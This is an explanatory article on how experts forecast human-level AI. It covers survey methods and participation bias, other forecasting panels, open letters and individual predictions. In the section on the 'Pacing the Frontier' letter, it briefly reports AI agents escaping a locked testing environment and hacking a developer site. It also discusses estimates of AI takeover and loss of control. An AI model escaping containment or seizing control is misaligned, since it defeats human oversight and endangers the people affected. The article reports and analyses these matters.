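Take two invented researchers. Anna gives HLMI a 50% chance within 10 years and a 90% chance within 30. Ben gives it a 10% chance within 30 years and a 50% chance within 90. Their own 50% dates are 10 and 90 years away, so the midpoint is 50 years. But in year 30 Anna's curve stands at 90% and Ben's at 10%, and the average is

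(90% + 10%) / 2 = 50%

The group's 50% date is therefore 30 years away, 20 years earlier than the midpoint. Neither of them thinks the odds are even in year 30, since Anna is nearly sure that HLMI will have arrived by then and Ben is nearly sure that it won't have.

After that the average climbs slowly. By year 90 Anna's curve is close to 100% but Ben's has only reached 50%, so the average is about 75%. In a divided group, the optimists make the early part of the forecast come sooner and the sceptics delay the later part. The FAOL forecast for 2023 is an extreme example. In Adamczewski's rerun, it reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110, but doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

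Those FAOL respondents were divided much as Anna and Ben are. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities they gave for 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The 50% date of 2116 is therefore a poor guide to what a typical member of the group expected. He found no such split for HLMI, although opinions on it also ranged widely.

Averaging the years instead would be worse. Because "never" counts as 100 million years, the average time to a 50% chance of FAOL comes to about 784,000 years. The median is a more reasonable alternative. If a third researcher, Carla, agrees with Ben about everything, the median 50% date is 90 years away. The averaged curve is at 37% in year 30 and about 67% in year 90, so it crosses 50% between those years. It gets there sooner than the median because it still includes Anna's higher probabilities.

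In the real data, switching from the mean to the median changes the early and late parts of the forecast but leaves the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL about the same. The gap between those two dates therefore comes from the questions, not the arithmetic. Adamczewski prefers the median, mainly because it gives the same result whether taken across years or across probabilities, but says he has very low confidence that it is the better choice.

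### How settled are the respondents' views?

Researchers as a group give very different dates for when machines will overtake people, depending on how the question is put. Someone who had already worked out a date should give roughly the same one however they were asked. The variation suggests that many researchers produce an estimate only when they fill in the survey, and that the questionnaire influences it. In 2023, about one respondent in thirteen gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, as if HLMI were less likely to have arrived by 2043 than by 2033. AI Impacts discarded those answers.

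Grace and colleagues similarly count the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They write that if small changes of wording move the answers this much, even the averaged answer to any one question is "not an accurate guide". They add that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate in other settings, and that AI researchers remain among the people best placed to guess. Averaging helps only to a limited extent here, because it cancels errors that go in different directions, and asking for probabilities moved the dates later in all three surveys for which AI Impacts has published the comparison.

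Adamczewski mentions a more radical reading, on which it would be wrong to say that experts disagree about the date, because expert opinion on it is "undefined or unstable". He regards this as a rather philosophical point and combines the answers anyway. Still, it helps explain why the survey results are so steady when the wording stays the same. The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. In 2023, respondents who had published at the two original conferences differed from the others by about three months. But a different version of the question, put to the same kind of people, moves the date by 17 years or by 69, so the steady results don't amount to a firm consensus on it.

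Changes from one survey to the next are safer to interpret than any single date, because AI Impacts has kept both wordings nearly constant. Between 2016 and 2022 the FAOL date moved 28 years later while the HLMI date barely moved, though few people answered the FAOL question in either year. Both dates have moved earlier in each survey since 2022. That shift is visible even though answers depend on whether people were asked for years or for probabilities, since the more cautious half of the 2023 sample gave 34 years, less than the 37 years that both halves together gave in 2022.

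## Do the people surveyed represent expert opinion?

AI Impacts treats anyone who has recently published at a leading AI venue as an expert. The rule is clear and keeps the organizers from picking people they agree with. But it counts a student with one co-authored paper the same as a professor with thirty years in the field. It also leaves out economists who study automation, robotics engineers who publish elsewhere, and people at companies that publish little.

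Most invited researchers do not take part. About 17% did in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Portfolio reports a rate of 10% for 2024, which includes people AI Impacts invited by mistake and later removed. If mistaken invitations were about as common among people who didn't reply as among those who did, the response rate among the intended researchers was still close to 10%.

Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, defends these rates in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. She also cites a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was larger than hers and had a response rate of 4%. The AI Impacts rates are therefore ordinary for surveys of this kind, but low response rates could make all such surveys unrepresentative.

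### Why silence matters

The problem is participation bias, which arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. Researchers who find human-level AI exciting or frightening may be more likely to open an email about the future of AI than those who think the subject is silly. If many people behave this way, the survey mainly reflects the views of researchers who are interested in the subject.

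For any opinion, the share of all invited researchers who hold it is

(response rate × share among those who replied) + (non-response rate × share among the rest)

Suppose half of those who replied in 2023 expected human-level machines by a particular year. The share for the whole group would be 7.5% (0.15 × 0.50) if none of the 85% who didn't reply agreed, and 92.5% (7.5% + 85%) if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the response rate can't rule out anything between them. Even if 40% of those who didn't reply agreed, the overall share would be 41.5%, which is a minority rather than an even split.

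Twice as many replies from the same kind of people would make the estimate more precise but no less biased. Judging the bias requires knowing why some people reply and others don't.

### Grace's reply

The median answer for the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similar was 5%. Critics suspect that people already worried about AI were more willing to take part and pushed this number up. Grace's reply is mainly about this result and relies mainly on evidence from 2023.

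AI Impacts wrote to each author individually and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, so the invitation gave people little reason to accept or decline because of their views on risk. It also paid participants, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to spend fifteen minutes on it. Most people would have had to open the survey and find the questions about extinction before they could decide to avoid them. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first comes up on the third.

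Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Grace also works out a worst case, where the five people who drop out of every 100 are the five least worried about extinction. The middle person of the original 100 is then the 45th of the remaining 95, counting up from the least worried, and that person's answer was still 5%.

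Some researchers may have recognized Grace's name or her links with AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI. In 2022 she tried sending invitations under different names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Response rates before reminders were 8 to 9% for all the combinations of logos. Rates did vary somewhat by affiliation, but in no pattern that made sense to her. Oxford alone did especially well, while Oxford with its Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly. She was trying to raise the response rate rather than run a careful experiment, and she changed other parts of the email at the same time.

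Grace's best evidence comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, that it had been a particular interest of theirs. This is roughly an upper limit on the share of AI safety researchers in the sample. Grace then looked only at people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median was also 5%, and these people are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise an alarm about AI.

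AI Impacts also looked up details about researchers who did not reply, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates, with two notable exceptions. Women took part at about 66% of the usual rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates took part at 84% of the usual rate. They expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier than others do, so a sample with more of them would have given a slightly earlier date.

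### How far the reply goes

Grace's evidence makes it very unlikely that the 5% median came from a group of people already deeply worried about AI. Removing everyone with more than a passing interest in the subject does not change the median, and too few people dropped out to have affected it.

Her evidence about people who never replied is much weaker. The respondents who had hardly thought about AI's social impacts still chose to take part, and they may differ from equally uninterested colleagues who didn't. The low dropout rate doesn't settle this either, since the $50 payment gave people who had started the survey a good reason to finish. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they were declining. Only twelve used it, out of tens of thousands by Grace's count, and two of them listed harm they expected from this kind of research among their reasons.

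The matching medians in Grace's comparison can also rule out only a large distortion, not a modest one. Respondents like round numbers, so many answer exactly 5%. If 25% of one group and 45% of another answered below 5%, both groups could still have a median of 5%, though the second would be noticeably less worried.

The reply is even weaker for the dates. The invitation did not mention the questions about risk, but it did say that the survey was about AI progress, which could attract people who expect a lot of progress and put off people who think such forecasts are worthless. Grace's check on uninterested respondents concerns their estimates of risk, and a group with typical estimates of risk could still give unusually early dates. The 2024 survey, which gave the date of 2042, also had a lower response rate than the survey she analyzes in most detail.

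Grace accepts that non-response bias is hard to eliminate, but she finds it implausible that the remaining bias affects the results much. She suggests paying some people far more than $50 to respond and seeing how their answers differ. If the higher payment drew in many more researchers and the predicted dates stayed the same, the worry would largely disappear. If the dates moved later, AI Impacts could estimate how much its usual sample leans toward early dates.

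In the 2023 survey, more than 400 published AI researchers gave HLMI at least an even chance of arriving within twenty years. Whatever the views of most of those surveyed, who didn't reply, it would be wrong to call this a fringe view that no serious researcher holds. But to say that *most* researchers hold it, one has to assume that those who didn't reply think much like those who did.

Grace's best evidence has a drawback. If people who have hardly considered AI's effects give the same answer as everyone else, enthusiasts probably aren't behind the result, but many of the responses aren't based on careful study of the question either. A sample can represent AI researchers well even if many of them aren't experts on what they are forecasting.

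### Researchers inside and outside the leading companies

Researchers at frontier companies, which build the most capable AI models, are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample. According to Portfolio, the survey team says this is because these companies have been publishing less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to invite. The gap would remain even if everyone invited had replied, because researchers who don't publish at those venues aren't invited.

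There is some evidence that company researchers think differently from academics, so it matters which of them a survey includes. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether AI would come to automate AI research and what obstacles there might be.

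Most of the frontier-company researchers saw a fairly clear path to that point through steady improvement of existing methods. The academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with an idea that changes the direction of a field, partly because even people can't tell in advance which ideas will do so. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and one company researcher expected gradual change with no sudden jump.

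The participants had their own explanations for the divide. Company researchers said they had seen how fast the systems improved and had seen earlier objections proved false. They also said their leaders encouraged regular discussions of self-improving AI. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and in which people remember decades of broken promises. One said that a researcher who raised such scenarios at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

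Each of these explanations also gives a reason to distrust one side. Academics may keep quiet about beliefs that would embarrass them. People who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a frontier company, so their beliefs may predate their inside experience. Some of the more skeptical participants pointed out that a company that depends on investors has a reason to exaggerate what its technology can do.

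The interviews can't show how common any of these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 agreed, a response rate of 14%, about the same as the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The team found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through related workshops, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training program. The interviewees had thought about the question far more than most, so their reasons are worth reading, but the number who held each view is a poor guide to opinion in the field.

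If the divide is real, a survey with more company researchers would probably have given earlier dates. The change might be small, since each person counts once and academics would still outnumber them. A reader might want to give company researchers extra weight because they see new systems before anyone else. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. If that happens, outside researchers would be forecasting from older evidence. But giving company researchers extra weight would also favor the views of people with money and careers at stake.

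A 2025 survey shows the more cautious side of the field. It was run by a panel on the future of AI research set up by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the society behind one of the six venues that AI Impacts uses. The panel surveyed the wider community, and 76% of the 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches (building much the same kind of system with more data and computing power) would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

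The AAAI question was about a method, although news reports sometimes treat the result as a rejection of early dates. Someone who thinks current approaches will fail can still expect a new one within ten years. The same person could, without contradiction, give HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 in one survey and answer "very unlikely" in the other. The AAAI result does conflict with the clear path that most of the company researchers described to Field and colleagues, if that path leads all the way to AGI.

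### Dates from other groups

Another way to check the AI Impacts sample is to compare its dates with those other groups have given. If the groups agreed closely, it would matter less who had answered any one survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions about AI every month. Its experts include economists and technologists as well as computer scientists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Members of the public answer the same questions, as do superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The institute published the results for April and May 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

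LEAP defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labor. This standard is easier to meet than HLMI in that the system needs no physical skills and may cost more than a person, but harder in that it has to outperform very good professionals at their own jobs.

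The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Treating the medians as if they were one person's answers, the overall chances are

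by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

and the chance reaches one half somewhere between the two, perhaps around 2057. That is fifteen years later than the AI Impacts date for HLMI, even though HLMI also includes all physical work. This is what one would expect if the AI Impacts surveys attract people who expect fast progress. But the two groups answered such different questions that the gap can't establish it.

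One of those differences is that LEAP asked when most panelists would *agree* that AGI exists. Agreement could come years after AGI arrives, or before it if people are easily impressed. The institute itself has confused the two. *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier post about the panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute issued a correction after a reader objected that the panelists had forecast what panelists would say, not what would happen. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate can still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid.

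Metaculus, a website where anyone can register and make forecasts, gives much earlier dates. On July 26, 2026, it showed August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. To meet the weaker standard, a single system must pass a version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person. It must also do well on tests of everyday reasoning and school mathematics, and learn an old video game. The stronger standard includes a harder Turing test, exam and programming questions, and assembling a detailed model car. A machine could pass all of these tests and still be unable to do most people's jobs. Sarma and colleagues describe a shift in these forecasts from about fifty years away to about five, even for standards that involve robotics.

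Leaders in AI safety give dates almost as early. In February 2026, before a summit on threats to humanity's survival, the organizers asked attendees for the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of existing. The median of the 59 public answers was 2033, and the middle half fell between 2031 and 2036. AGI here meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, whether or not employers adopted it. The definition of a fully automatable job is nearly word for word the one AI Impacts uses for full automation of labor (FAOL), yet AI Impacts' respondents put the automation of *all* jobs at 2098, sixty-five years later. The need to automate the last tenth of jobs may explain some of that gap, but hardly all of it.

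Selection probably explains much of the rest. People who think AGI is a century away are unlikely to make a career of protecting the world from it, and even less likely to attend such a summit. The latest of the 59 dates was 2045. The near-agreement among them is much better evidence of who attends than of when AGI will arrive.

The October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers adds little. Alliancy's French report on it, *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, omits the response rate and how Cybernews found the respondents, so nobody can tell which researchers they represent.

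| Who gave the forecast | What has to happen | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, December 2024 | machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Published AI researchers, December 2024 | machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | most panelists agree that AI beats very good professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
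| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | the same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | one system passes four tests of language, reasoning, mathematics and play | 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | one system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | 2032 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI could automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025 | 2033 |

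Every date in the table is less than a century away, so the claim that experts see at least an even chance of human-level AI within a hundred years holds for every group. A claim about the 2030s fits the forecasts of the safety leaders and Metaculus, but not those of the published researchers or the LEAP experts. The 2028 date is for something that few people would call surpassing human intelligence.

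### Knowing AI and knowing how to forecast

All of this depends on people who know about AI being the right experts to ask, and they may not be. Understanding how a technology works is a different skill from predicting when it will arrive. An engineer can tell you whether a bridge design will stand, but the opening date also depends on the budget, the permits and the weather, so a clerk who has watched fifty bridges go up may predict it better.

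AI researchers know which methods have failed and why, and they can spot obstacles that an outsider would miss. But when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives also depends on how much investors will spend, how many chips factories can make, what governments allow, and whether a robot that can wire a house will ever cost less than an electrician. Researchers learn very little about most of these from working on neural networks. Even within AI, a specialist in translation may know no more about robot hands than an interested reader does.

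Forecasting is a different skill from research. Good forecasters start from how often similar things have happened, adjust their estimates in small steps as new information arrives, and try to be well calibrated, so that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. People learn this by making many forecasts and finding out soon afterwards whether they were right. Researchers get quick feedback on their experiments, but rarely on their predictions about the field as a whole.

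Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions with answers within months or a few years, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to events decades away. No one has a record of forecasting human-level AI, because it has not happened. Sarma and colleagues count this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main problems. They also note that people with similar training, working in the same organization with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing. If so, surveying a more representative set of AI researchers would give a better picture of their disagreement but would not eliminate it.

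LEAP lets us compare the two kinds of expertise directly, and their dates for AGI barely differ, at 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. LEAP also asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median answers of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The superforecasters gave the earlier date on both questions, even though specialists might be expected to be more optimistic about their own subject. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the two groups probably read many of the same articles and forecasts and so didn't reach their views separately.

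Grace calls the survey numbers rough estimates in AI Impacts' answers to critics, and she does not claim that AI researchers are reliable forecasters. She says the numbers are often a better reason to study a problem urgently than to act on the exact figures. She still defends asking researchers, because every decision about whether to regulate AI or speed it up rests on somebody's guess about the future. She argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

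## What have experts said in open letters and public statements?

Besides answering surveys, AI researchers have signed a series of public statements about where the technology is heading. Even a long list of famous signatories is a different kind of evidence from a survey result.

People who sign an open letter choose themselves, and nobody counts those who read it and disagreed, those who agreed but worried about their employer's reaction, or those who never saw it. The low response rates of the AI Impacts surveys are also a serious weakness, but survey organizers decide whom to ask, so they know how many people didn't reply.

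A signer also can't adjust the text to fit their own view. Suppose three researchers put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 1%, 10% and 60%, and all think that even 1% would justify a large effort to prevent it. All three could honestly sign a call for that effort, and readers couldn't work out their estimates from the list of names, whereas a survey would have recorded three different numbers.

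Letters have one advantage over anonymous surveys, which is that readers can see who holds the view and judge what that person knows.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it when it appeared on May 30, 2023, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

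The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that leaders from Meta had not signed.

The sentence gives no date or probability. Someone can sign it while thinking that extinction is very unlikely, or that human-level AI won't arrive this century, just as people can want governments to prevent nuclear war without expecting one. The statement is good evidence that some of the field's leading figures worry about extinction, but it isn't evidence about when machines will surpass people.

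### The 2025 call for a prohibition

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signers on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later put the number above 50,000.

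This statement doesn't say when superintelligence will arrive either, but its preamble and press release both mention timeframes. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* quotes the preamble, which says only that many leading companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence "in the coming decade". In the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which the institute's website now dates to 2026, Hardin (2026) goes further and writes that "leading AI experts believe" such systems are less than ten years away.

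Signing the statement did not mean agreeing with the press release. A researcher who thinks superintelligence is a century away could consistently sign, while one who expects it in five years and looks forward to it would refuse. The press release's claim is true of some leading experts, but published researchers as a group gave a much later date, 2042, even for the less demanding threshold of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

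The signers didn't agree on what a prohibition meant. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, signed and said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Many of the best-known signers were not AI experts. They included Prince Harry, the musician will.i.am and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The list is better evidence of how widely the worry has spread than of what specialists think.

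### Company employees ask for a way to slow down

Everyone who signed "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, worked at a company that builds advanced AI. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

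The signers write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", but the letter gives no date. They see "a real risk" that AI will then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

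Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported an early total of more than 1,200 signatures, and Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 by August 2. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a rough estimate of the share of staff who signed, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or 4% of the three together.

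The 96% of staff who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree, since many may never have considered signing. The count also covers every kind of employee. A copy of the list by GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. Senior scientists seem to have signed at a far higher rate. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI all signed.

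Seventy of the first 1,134 signers left public comments, and their views differ widely even though they signed the same text. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that the companies are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Michael Tontchev, an engineer at Meta, expected superhuman AI in three to ten years. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were most likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's course "insane and suicidal".

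Some signers had doubts about the remedy. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. He signed anyway because he would rather have a planned attempt than a panicked one.

The wording was loose enough for all of them to sign. For example, the signers want the option to buy time to "address emerging risks". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that this could refer to today's security breaches or to machines replacing humanity. thezvi agrees that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but defends it as necessary for wide support. The ambiguity may have been good politics, but we can't tell from a signature which of the two dangers the signer had in mind.

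### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., September 2026) sets out a longer case. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, as well as economists and a philosopher. A paper is more useful than a letter here because it gives reasons that other people can check.

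Its main claim about timing is that AI is heading toward doing most, and perhaps all, of the work of AI research within a few years. That work is research and development in one industry, done almost entirely on computers. Machines could do it and still be unable to wire a house, so the claim is compatible with an HLMI date decades later. Chan and colleagues give no date for machines surpassing people at everything.

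They do mention mid-2028 as the time by which AI might carry out AI research projects that take a person months. The date comes from extending a trend. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a human expert needs, used to double about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. The result depends heavily on which rate continues. Suppose AI can now do tasks that take a person 16 hours. Reaching tasks of about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work, takes five more doublings:

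5 × 3 months = 15 months

5 × 7 months = 35 months

So the slower rate would add more than a year and a half. Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative.

They then ask whether automated research would set off an intelligence explosion, the feedback loop that AI Impacts also asked about. Good ideas become harder to find over time, which works against the loop. In the paper's simplest model, which assumes full automation and ignores limits on computing power and data,

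growth rate of software quality = c × A^(λ − β)

where *A* is the quality of the software, *c* is a constant, λ measures how much extra research labor helps and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, progress speeds up as the software improves. If it is smaller, progress fades.

Estimates from past AI research average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

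The calculation is very sensitive to its inputs, which are estimates for three areas of AI research. In two of them, the 90% range includes values at which progress would fade instead. Long training runs, a shortage of computing power for experiments, or a few tasks that resist automation could also slow progress. The paper therefore concludes only that there is "a coherent pathway" to an explosion that fits the evidence so far. That is still a more serious view of the possibility than the typical respondent took in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

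Some of the same people signed or helped to write several of these texts, so adding up the names on each would overstate how many experts support them. Hinton and Bengio signed the statements of 2023 and 2025 and helped to write the paper. Pachocki and Clark signed "Pacing the Frontier" two months before the paper came out. Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley and Meta, signed the 2023 statement and the July letter and helped to write the paper.

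### What individual experts have forecast

Some experts have been more specific when speaking for themselves. Their forecasts are for different things, so the table gives each one's threshold.

| Expert | Where and when | What would happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | essay, October 2024 | "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | possibly as early as 2026, possibly much later |
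| Yoshua Bengio | press release, October 2025 | AI surpasses most individuals at most cognitive tasks | could be "within just a few years" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | television interview, November 2026 | AI becomes more intelligent than people | three to ten years |
| Andrej Karpathy | interview with Dwarkesh Patel | artificial general intelligence (AGI) | about a decade |
| Yann LeCun | reported by Alliancy, September 2026 | human-level intelligence | no date, but language models are "not a viable path" |
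| Gary Marcus | reported by Expansión, September 2026 | AGI | OpenAI's Astra model has not reached it |

Of the statements that give a time, Bengio's sets the lowest threshold, because a system that beats most individuals at most mental tasks could still lose to the best people at all of them. Both he and Amodei wrote "could", which doesn't specify how likely the outcome is. If Amodei's "powerful AI" has not appeared by the end of 2026, that won't prove him wrong, because he allowed that it might take much longer.

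Hinton's dates have moved the furthest. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than humans were 30 to 50 years away or more. That month he gave a new range of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. In November 2026 he said three to ten years, according to Amar Ujala (2026), an Indian newspaper. In calendar years, his range went from 2028–2043 to 2029–2036, so the main change since 2023 is that his latest date is seven years earlier.

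Headlines make the change look larger. Amar Ujala's headline mentions only the three years. Other reports that week attributed to Hinton a shorter forecast by Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The headline of NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026), a Turkish report, attributes to the "father of AI" a new warning that humanity could lose control within three years. According to the report's text, Christiano gave the three-year figure, while Hinton recalled his own earlier "within ten years" and found Christiano's view worrying.

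Christiano's forecast also differed in that it was about AI systems taking control of what happens on Earth, not merely becoming smarter than people. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). In November he compared the risk of a takeover to a coin toss, but only if nobody intervenes and the companies build as fast as they can. Without that condition, his estimate would seem to have more than tripled in two months.

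### Doubting the date, the method or the possibility

News reports often call LeCun, Marcus and Karpathy skeptics, but they are skeptical about different things. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is a skeptic only compared with people who expect AGI within a year or two. He expects it in about a decade, which is still earlier than the 2042 date that published researchers gave for HLMI, though AGI is usually an easier standard.

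LeCun, another Turing Award winner, doubts the method behind large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. He thinks machines need to learn how the physical world works in some other way, but he has said for years that they will eventually surpass people. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also thinks today's approach is missing something, and he wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. Neither objection rules out an early date, since someone could find the missing method soon.

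A few writers deny that machines can ever surpass human intelligence. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human intelligence comes from a system so complex that no mathematical model of it could run on a computer. Even if they are right about the brain, machines might still outperform it. Engineers built aircraft that fly faster than any bird without modeling a bird in detail. Some respondents to the Cybernews poll also said that nobody can build AGI, but outright denial is rare among the researchers who appear in these debates. Most of the public disagreement is about when and how it will happen.

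### Who gains from these claims

When the heads of AI companies signed the 2023 statement, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy. The suspicion is reasonable, because saying that a product might threaten humanity makes it sound powerful, and that attracts investors. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow may also keep out smaller rivals. Joseph Krisciunas, an OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", called his endorsement conflicted and said he was firmly opposed to "regulatory capture", where an industry bends regulation to its own benefit.

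The other participants have interests too. Safety organizations raise money and recruit staff by warning of the danger. Hinton gave his latest forecast in an interview where he discussed his forthcoming book. LeCun left Meta to start a company that is developing an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors lose faith in them. Marcus has defended his rival approach for decades. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, a founder of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed a 10% extinction figure from Hinton as "not grounded on science". Nvidia earns most of its money from the AI boom, which a slowdown would interrupt.

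Having an interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. LeCun and the companies that sell language models hold opposite views on whether these models lead to human-level intelligence. Each side has an interest in its own view, but one of them must be right.

An interest does change how much we can learn from someone's word alone. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive within five years, and the head of an AI company announces that it will. If there was a 90% chance that she would say this if it were true and an 80% chance that she would say it anyway, your estimate should rise only to

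(0.50 × 0.90) / (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.80) = 53%

Her announcement is nearly worthless as evidence, but it gives you no reason to go below 50% unless you think she was more likely to make it if it were false.

A statement is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests. Employees who own shares in an AI company and ask for a way to slow it down could lose money if a slowdown ever comes. But signing the letter does them little harm today, and because both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, signing took less courage than it would have against their employers' wishes.

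Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word is better still. Chan and colleagues cite a report in which Anthropic estimates that AI did 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. If accurate, this estimate matters a great deal for the forecasts, but Anthropic made it and has an interest in the result. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report such figures in a standard form to governments and outside auditors.

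## How accurate have expert forecasts about AI been?

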